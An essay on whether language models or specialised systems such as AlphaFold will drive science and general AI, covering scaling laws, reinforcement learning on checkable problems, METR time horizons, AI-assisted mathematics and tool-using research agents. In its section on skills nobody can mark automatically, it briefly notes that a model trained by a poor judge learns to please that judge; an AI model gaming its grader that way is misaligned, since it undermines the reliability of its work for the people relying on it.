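John Jumper filled AlphaFold 2 with purpose-built parts, but he thinks building general intelligence that way is tempting and often a mistake. For example, a researcher might decide that intelligence needs concepts and write a component to hold them. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that many such abilities have instead come from "desperately trying to predict the next token really, really well". He stresses "really, really well" because a model that predicts only moderately well doesn't develop them. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, its remaining mistakes are more often where predicting the next token requires following an argument or keeping track of who knows what.

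Scaling laws describe how much it costs to remove those mistakes. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes in 2022 and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

$L$ is the average penalty for predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If developers split their compute, $C\approx 6ND$ FLOP, optimally between model size and training data, the removable part of the penalty falls in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$.

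The team's 70-billion-weight model had a removable penalty of about 0.25. Cutting it to 0.20 would take about 4 times as much compute. Going from 0.20 to 0.15 would take another 6.5 times as much, and from 0.15 to 0.10 another 14 times. All three cuts together would take about 390 times the original compute. Jumper describes the same pattern when he says that results improve linearly only while effort grows exponentially, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to get the useful concepts with less effort.

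The constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, refitted the same data in 2024. They estimated that halving the removable penalty takes about 50 times as much compute, compared with about 90 in the original fit. A bigger limitation is that the law predicts an average penalty, and nobody has a formula that turns the penalty into abilities. A fall of 0.05 might make no visible difference, or it might let a model finish a calculation it used to get wrong. Developers can be fairly confident that a larger training run will produce a model that predicts text better, but they are betting that better prediction will keep producing new abilities.

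### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the developers' answer to Silver and Sutton. For each problem, the training program samples several attempts from the model, say eight, each with its own chain of working. A checker then marks them. It may compare the final answer with the known one, run tests on a piece of software, or pass a proof to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Each attempt $y_i$ earns a reward $r_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ and moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

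$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and $p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave to attempt $y_i$ at problem $x$.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25, so the update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The model doesn't need worked solutions from people. If checking its own work leads to right answers more often, the model learns to check more often. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1-Zero model this way and raised its score on an American mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

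If all eight attempts fail, though, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining provides one.

Reinforcement learning may also add less ability than it appears to. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models given hundreds of attempts at each problem could solve at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. This suggests the extra training mostly made right answers come up sooner. But these were fairly modest models working on exercises. A base model seems very unlikely to find a long proof of an open problem, which needs thousands of correct steps in a row, in any realistic number of attempts.

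### What the measurements show

Epoch combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index. It assumes that model $m$'s score on test $b$ is about

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because the tests overlap, Epoch can compare models that never took the same ones. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126, GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. The units are arbitrary, but the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 without an obvious slowdown.

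Progress may be faster inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI. However, thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The steady rise in public models is much better established than the recent acceleration.

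METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It records how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, mostly software tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. These are some of its estimates:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
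| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures come from January 2026, before a METR correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Once a model passes almost everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with that collection of tasks, so we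 can't tell from them whether the best models of late 2026 have horizons of two days or two weeks.

METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the results were much worse for tasks that require judgment.

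FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because between them Epoch corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Even so, faulty questions can explain only part of such a large rise.

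### From literature searches to the Riemann hypothesis

The most persuasive part of the case for LLMs is probably that they have repeatedly passed their supposed limits, and the clearest example is mathematics. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the list's owner had missed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI's most immediate use in his field was to save time on tedious work such as literature searches.

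A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results for fewer than one in ten.

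In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

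A Lean proof doesn't settle every question either. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. In October, OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examined it, so outsiders have no reason yet to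 count it as a result.

The best-verified breakthrough is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with an internal version of Claude and released it on 20 November. A day later, volunteers and developers from the Lean community certified the proof in a post on the community's blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the conjecture, and dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic.

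Claude had help from Alpöge, who started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He has spent years preparing for this problem and hasn't revealed his prompts or how much compute he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A month earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve the problem together by 2050.

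These results seriously weaken the claim that an LLM can only repeat what people already know, but they don't show that it can succeed without human knowledge. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created.

### When the text runs out

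Under the 2022 scaling law, halving the removable penalty also takes roughly ten times as much text. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the next halving would need around 150 trillion and the one after that 1,500 trillion. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Jumper also says the internet is finite, and concludes that it would be wrong to give up research on network design.

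Reinforcement learning relieves the shortage of training text where answers can be checked automatically, because the model produces its own attempts to learn from. A program can also generate unlimited new arithmetic problems, though interesting problems in biology are harder to find. METR saw no sign that data, compute or algorithms would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR's understanding changed several times during the Anthropic study and that METR isn't confident in this conclusion. The results of 2026 make it look unlikely that a lack of text will soon halt progress, but they don't show what would replace text in fields without automatic checks.

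### Reliability on real work

A model that succeeds at half its tasks is of limited use if nobody can tell which ones it got right. Mistakes also add up over tasks with many steps. If ten steps must all go right, a system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the job in only 11 per cent of cases. Raising its accuracy to 99 per cent per step increases that to 90 per cent.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI use inside their own companies. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extending METR's trend would suggest. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. This is some of the best evidence against the optimists, although it comes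 from few companies and covers only a few months.

Mathematicians can tolerate much lower reliability. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of proving a theorem, 40 independent attempts give a 98.5 per cent chance of at least one proof, and Lean can pick it out. Programmers with good tests can do something similar, but a drug company can't if it takes years to discover which of the 40 suggestions was right. The mathematics results therefore answer the reliability objection only for work that is quick and cheap to check.

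### Skills that nobody can mark automatically

Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a person can follow it, and the models' writing is much worse than their logic. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a full written version of the proof would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge chose not to publish one. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, though another mathematician found that the ones he looked at cited earlier work unusually well.

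A computer could check the work of shortening the Riemann proof, but it can't check in the same way whether an explanation of the proof is clear. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude had cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within five days. A computer can count those lines and confirm that the proof still works. To explain the proof, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the basic argument in 15 steps, and in December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes as the first accessible version. Two other explanations, each over 1,000 pages, relied heavily on AI, and no independent person had fully reviewed them by the start of December.

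In its November tests, METR found a similar weakness outside mathematics. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

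Supporters can reply that people or other models can grade the answers, and that skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work. Some probably will, since careful reasoning helps with most things. But a model that learns from a poor judge learns to please that judge, as Silver and Sutton warned in their cake recipe example. This objection has held up better than any other through 2026, and it matters a great deal for general AI because much of what skilled people are paid for is judgment.

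### Learning after training

Developers work around an LLM's fixed weights by letting it keep notes, search them later and remind itself of its goals. Jumper thinks these methods help, but says nobody has worked out how to train what a model does with an external memory back into the network, so that it no longer needs the memory.

With notes and an expert in charge, a language model can contribute to six weeks of productive research despite lacking continual learning. Alpöge worked with Claude from 6 October to 16 November, and their growing library of Lean code presumably preserved each step they had established. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, though, because the model can reuse a proved theorem from the library without remembering the proof.

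Much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. A hospital could train its own copy of an LLM on its records every few months, but the model might then forget much of what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Without this training, the model would depend on finding the right note at the right moment, however long the hospital had used it.

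## The case for combining language models with specialised ones

An LLM doesn't have to learn a skill if it can call on a system that already has it. Some researchers therefore see no need to choose between LLMs and specialised models. They imagine an LLM that reads the literature, plans the work and writes code, and that runs a specialised model such as AlphaFold when that model would give a better answer.

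John Jumper said in *What's next for AlphaFold* (MIT Technology Review, November 2025) that some machines can now read science and do some scientific reasoning, while others are superhuman at predicting protein structures. He asked how to get the two to work together.

### Programs that an LLM writes and a computer marks

One design needs only an LLM and an automatic test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is ordinary software that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

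1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. An LLM proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. Good versions go into a database for later rounds, along with some that are merely unusual, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

The LLM's weights never change, so everything the system learns is in the database. The system can also work when the LLM is wrong most of the time, because a bad program only gets a low score.

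AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The LLM improved a search program through a series of changes, and that program, not the LLM itself, found the method.

Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be nested. A large matrix splits into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, each block splits in the same way, and the saving applies at every level. For matrices with $n$ rows, the number of multiplications grows as

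$$n^{\log_4 48}\approx n^{2.792}\quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{\log_4 49}\approx n^{2.807}.$$

A matrix with 1,024 rows requires five levels of nesting, and $(48/49)^5\approx0.90$, so the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications. Software wouldn't necessarily run 10 per cent faster, because this count ignores additions and the time spent moving data. Shmuel Winograd also found a method with 48 multiplications in the 1960s, but it assumes that $ab=ba$, which isn't generally true of blocks, so it can't be nested.

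This is a real discovery, and anyone can check it. But AlphaEvolve's evaluator does arithmetic, so it isn't a specialised model in the sense that AlphaFold is. The result supports combining LLMs with automatic checks, and the design works only where somebody can write a good check.

### Giving an LLM a biologist's software

Answers in biology can seldom be scored instantly, so the other design uses the LLM more like a research assistant with access to a lot of software. In 2025, Kexin Huang and colleagues at Stanford described Biomni, which they built by collecting about 150 specialised tools, 59 databases and 105 software packages. Given a question, Biomni picks the tools that look relevant, drafts a plan, writes code to run them, reads the output and revises the plan. One of the tools looks up AlphaFold's predictions. Anthropic entered the same field in 2026 with Claude Science, a version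 of its assistant for biology and drug discovery, according to Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026).

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published a test of a similar system, Robin, in May 2025. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Robin's agents searched published papers and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and clear debris. Robin then listed existing compounds that might do this, and an LLM ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

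People tested ten of the compounds on cultured cells. Another of Robin's agents analysed the measurements and found that one compound, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the clearing. Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes had become more active, and then a second list of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

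People chose the disease and did all the laboratory work, while Robin chose the strategy, the drugs and the follow-up experiment. Laboratory experiments confirmed that ripasudil makes cultured cells engulf more material, but did not test whether it slows the disease in an animal or a patient. Eye researchers already knew about ROCK blockers, so Robin's contribution was to connect a known kind of drug with a new use. It would be useful to know whether eye specialists with the same budget would have picked better drugs.

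The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is closer to what Jumper was asking for than Robin, which didn't use a structure predictor either. A group of LLM agents, with high-level guidance from a person, designed a procedure for adapting nanobodies (small antibodies) to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The procedure used three specialised programs: ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, to assess mutations; a version of AlphaFold to predict how each altered nanobody would fit the virus; and an older program, Rosetta, to estimate how tightly it would bind. Of 92 designs, two bound better to recent variants and still bound well to the original virus.

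Two out of 92 is a low success rate, but a laboratory can test 92 proteins fairly cheaply, and antibodies are one of AlphaFold's weak points. The experiment shows that LLMs can set up a sensible procedure around specialised models, though not that it is better than one experts would have set up.

### A drug question in three parts

Suppose a team wants a drug for a disease that slowly scars the lungs. A combined system would divide the work roughly as follows, and each part can fail in a different way.

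The LLM searches papers and genetic databases, compares gene activity in healthy and scarred tissue, and recommends a protein to block. The papers may be wrong, or the LLM may misread them or favour proteins merely because they are well studied. The most dangerous error is probably confusing cause and effect. A gene can be very active in scarred tissue because the body is trying to repair the damage, in which case blocking its protein would make the patient worse.

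The team uses the structure predictor to find molecules that fit. A model such as AlphaFold 3 will suggest a position for almost any molecule, including one that doesn't bind, so the team also needs a confidence score or another program to identify the ones that do. If 10 of 5,000 molecules bind, and the screen catches 8 of them but wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others, it will pass 8 real binders and about 50 false ones. Only 14 per cent of its hits will be real, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of the molecules correctly.

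**Researchers test the hits in the laboratory.** A binding test removes most false hits, and a test on lung cells shows whether blocking the protein reduces scarring. But cells in a dish lack most of what surrounds them in a lung, so a drug that works in the dish can still fail in patients.

Errors can also enter when one part of the system passes its work to the next. If the LLM summarises a low-confidence prediction as "the molecule binds here", later steps may treat that as fact. Jumper distinguishes prediction from understanding. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that to understand something is to predict it from a few facts that one person can pass on to another, almost few enough to fit on an index card. AlphaFold makes predictions, but people have to work out the understanding for themselves. An LLM can easily write an explanation that short, but it may be wrong even if it is fluent.

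An independent measurement is the best protection against a wrong prediction. Jumper described a study in which researchers took a blurry electron microscope picture of a protein that carries cholesterol and found that AlphaFold's predicted shape fitted almost exactly inside the blur. The prediction supplied detail missing from the picture, and the close fit made it much less likely that the prediction was wrong.

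Some invented numbers show which errors matter most. Suppose the team has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right protein, an 80 per cent chance of finding a molecule that binds it, and a 30 per cent chance that such a molecule becomes a safe and effective drug. The chance of success is

$$0.10\times0.80\times0.30=2.4\%.$$

A perfect structure predictor would raise the overall chance of success only to 3 per cent, while tripling the chance of choosing the right protein would raise it to 7.2 per cent. If the real numbers are similar, improving the LLM's choice of protein would help most, but that choice also takes the longest to check.

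### What Hassabis and Sutskever think is missing

Combining existing systems may be enough to speed up science, but general AI probably needs more. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize with Jumper, expects general AI to build on today's methods. The AI Corner quotes him as saying that he can't see these methods turning out to be a "dead end", although one or two things might be missing. In an interview that CMSWire published, he suggested that these might be continual learning, better memory, and more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

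In April 2026 his list also included better reasoning and more consistent performance, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that later in the year he expected general AI within two to three years, defining it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, and says he has admitted using urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously.

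A protein predictor can't supply any of the things on Hassabis's list. If an LLM forgets what it learned on its last project, connecting it to AlphaFold won't fix that. Combining LLMs with specialised tools therefore mostly answers the question about scientific results. The route to general AI depends on whether developers can add memory and continual learning to LLMs or need a different design.

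Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less confident in today's methods. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and computing power will still bring improvements but are unlikely to produce leaps as fundamental as those of the past decade, so the field is returning to research. He thinks one of the most basic problems is that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

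If he is right, the weakness would affect combined systems too. An LLM that runs a structure predictor has to detect when a protein is unlike anything in the predictor's training data, and that is a kind of generalisation.

SSI published no research in its first two years, but in August 2026 rumours spread that it was about to release its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expected an LLM, while Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* guessed that SSI's approach might not be built on LLMs as we know them. Xataka also argued that Nvidia would not have invested $5 billion in SSI the month before unless it was reasonably sure that the work was making progress. But Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it has other reasons to invest in one.

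### What happened to AlphaFold's makers

By the summer of 2026, most of the people who built AlphaFold had moved to other work, several of them to LLMs. Jumper had already switched from science to Google's AI coding tools before he left the company, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. He announced in June that he was joining Anthropic, and Exame reports that his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel did the same.

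In late July, the Financial Times reported the end of DeepMind's dedicated AlphaFold team. According to Exame's summary of the report, over the previous year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers, and nearly a quarter of those who had been full-time employees had left the company. In Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research, says that for nine years each project had pursued a concrete "grand challenge" but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now builds systems around Gemini, its LLM, to assist researchers and perhaps eventually automate parts of the scientific method.

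The staff moves are weak evidence that even AlphaFold's makers have given up on specialised models. Randolph reports that many of the moves were already more than a year old, so they weren't a sudden response to events in 2026. DeepMind also regarded the job as done. In November 2025, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues wrote in *AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 had "solved the protein structure prediction problem". John Moult, the CASP co-founder, was not surprised that the company had moved on. "They did it," he told Randolph. "What's the next mission?" When a team breaks up because it has reached its goal, we learn little about whether its approach would work on another problem.

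Some of the authors moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics rather than LLMs. Both companies confirmed Jumper's move to Anthropic, and he planned to take some time off first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He had not said what he would do there when he announced his departure, so he could be building protein models.

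Kohli's remark is better evidence because it describes a company's strategy rather than individual careers. It suggests that DeepMind now puts LLMs at the centre of its scientific work, which fits the combined view at least as well as the view that LLMs will replace specialised models. Hassabis gives the most direct support to people who think LLMs crowded out other work. According to Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA*, he said in April 2026 that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold" if the choice had been his. He was in a good position to know what the chatbot race had displaced, but he didn't name the projects, which makes the loss harder to judge.

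### Who gets the credit

If the lung project succeeds, we can't divide the credit by asking whether it would have failed without each contributor. It might have failed without the LLM, the structure predictor or the chemists, so that test gives each of them full credit. AlphaEvolve has the same problem on a smaller scale. When Novikov and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, including the evolutionary loop and the stronger LLM, the results got worse each time.

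Each part's contribution is better judged by how hard it would be to replace. Biologists studying the protein midnolin used AlphaFold to pair it with some 500 others, and did the planning that an LLM might do today. Without AlphaFold, they would have needed up to 500 experimental structures, which would have cost $50 million at Jumper's rough price, so AlphaFold was the hardest part to replace. In AlphaEvolve, most of the credit belongs to the LLM, because a competent programmer could write the evaluator, but suggesting thousands of sensible changes to a program, as the LLM does, would exhaust any human team.

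The claim that progress "depends on" LLMs can therefore become true but uninformative. If nearly every laboratory uses an LLM to plan its work and write its code, nearly every discovery will depend on one, just as nearly every discovery already depends on computers. A funder still wouldn't know whether to pay for a better LLM, a better structure predictor or more measurements, because that depends on which part is holding a given project back. The combined view is also hard to disprove if any LLM that calls a tool counts as evidence for it. To pass a fair test, the combination would have to beat both an LLM working without the specialised model and experts using the specialised model without the LLM.

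## Where specialised and general systems were tested on the same problem

Specialised and general systems have been tested on a few of the same problems, including protein structure, olympiad mathematics and a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. The results bear on an old argument about whether a system built around human knowledge of its subject can keep outperforming competing systems once they get more computing power.

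### The bitter lesson and Jumper's reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding their own knowledge of the subject. This always helps at first, but within a few years much more computation is available and the added knowledge has stopped helping or even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a method that can use the extra computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation is available.

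His examples include the program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

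Sutton's essay is about methods, and a general method can produce a system that does only one thing. The 1997 program, for example, used general search but could only play chess. The essay therefore doesn't predict that LLMs will win, though people often read it that way.

Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't love Sutton's lesson "as people try and apply it", and that AlphaFold 2 is the opposite of it, because data are finite. Computation gets cheaper every year, but the Protein Data Bank grows only as fast as experimenters can solve structures. By his count, it held about 140,000 structures when his team built AlphaFold 2 and holds around 200,000 now. A team that can't get more examples has to learn more from each one, and he estimates that AlphaFold 2's design was worth a hundredfold increase in data. Trained on the same structures, its purpose-built network easily beat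 the first AlphaFold's image-recognition network, which is the reverse of Sutton's pattern.

Jumper doesn't defend every idea that an expert might build in. At one stage, AlphaFold 2 still had some convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. A colleague deleted them, and the smaller network was more accurate. AlphaFold 3 later dropped the symmetric attention, and symmetries are on Sutton's list of things researchers should stop building in. Jumper and Sutton differ mainly over what to do when data run short, which Sutton's essay barely discusses. A computer can generate as many games of chess or Go as researchers need, but it can't generate new experimental structures.

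### Replacing the alignment with a language model

Biologists do have one kind of protein data in enormous quantities, which is sequences. A protein language model learns from them directly. ESM-2, which Alexander Rives's team at Meta released in 2022, is a transformer that learned by filling in hidden amino acids. For a set of hidden positions $M$, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{i\in M}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

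This is the same penalty used to train an LLM to predict the next token, except that ESM-2 uses the sequence on both sides of the gap. According to *GeoEPred*, a study that used ESM-2 to classify bacterial proteins, the version with 650 million weights was trained on about 65 million sequences.

AlphaFold uses an alignment of a protein's relatives each time it predicts a structure, while ESMFold relies on what its language model, ESM-2, learned in training. Suppose a family of proteins nearly always pairs a K at position 2 with an E at position 5, because the two residues touch. The alignment given to AlphaFold shows this pattern. ESM-2 receives one sequence with position 5 hidden, so to predict the E it must have learned in training that the two residues go together in proteins of this kind. That knowledge is in its weights and shapes the numbers it computes for each residue. ESMFold feeds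 those numbers into a folding network that resembles AlphaFold's.

ESMFold skips the database search, which saves a lot of time and computing power, so *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* included it as an option for large-scale work. But the model may have learned little about a rare protein family. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University said his team had found the first ESMFold not especially good at unusual structures.

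ESM-2 is an LLM only in the broad sense. It has learned from proteins alone and can't read a sentence of English.

### SimpleFold, a plainer network

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how many of AlphaFold's special parts a good predictor needs. Their model, developed at Apple, has no alignment, pair table, triangle updates or symmetric attention. It consists of ordinary transformer blocks, much like those in image generators, and takes its information about the sequence from ESM-2. The researchers rotated the training structures at random to teach the network that a protein can face any direction.

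SimpleFold builds a structure by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The training program mixes the true atom positions $x$ with random ones $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network sees the mixture and learns to predict $x-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the structure. Suppose an atom belongs 10 Å along some axis and its random position is 0. At $t=0.3$ it sits at 3 Å, and the right answer is +10. To fold a new protein, the program starts with random positions and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

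The usual measure in these comparisons is the TM-score,

$$\text{TM}=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2},$$

where $L$ is the number of residues, $d_i$ is how far residue $i$ lies from its true position once the two structures are overlaid, and $d_0$ is a scale that depends on the protein's length. For 150 residues $d_0$ is about 4.6 Å, so a residue that is off by that much counts half. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. Wang and colleagues report these averages for CAMEO22, a collection of 183 proteins, and for 70 harder ones from CASP14:

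| Model | Uses an alignment | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

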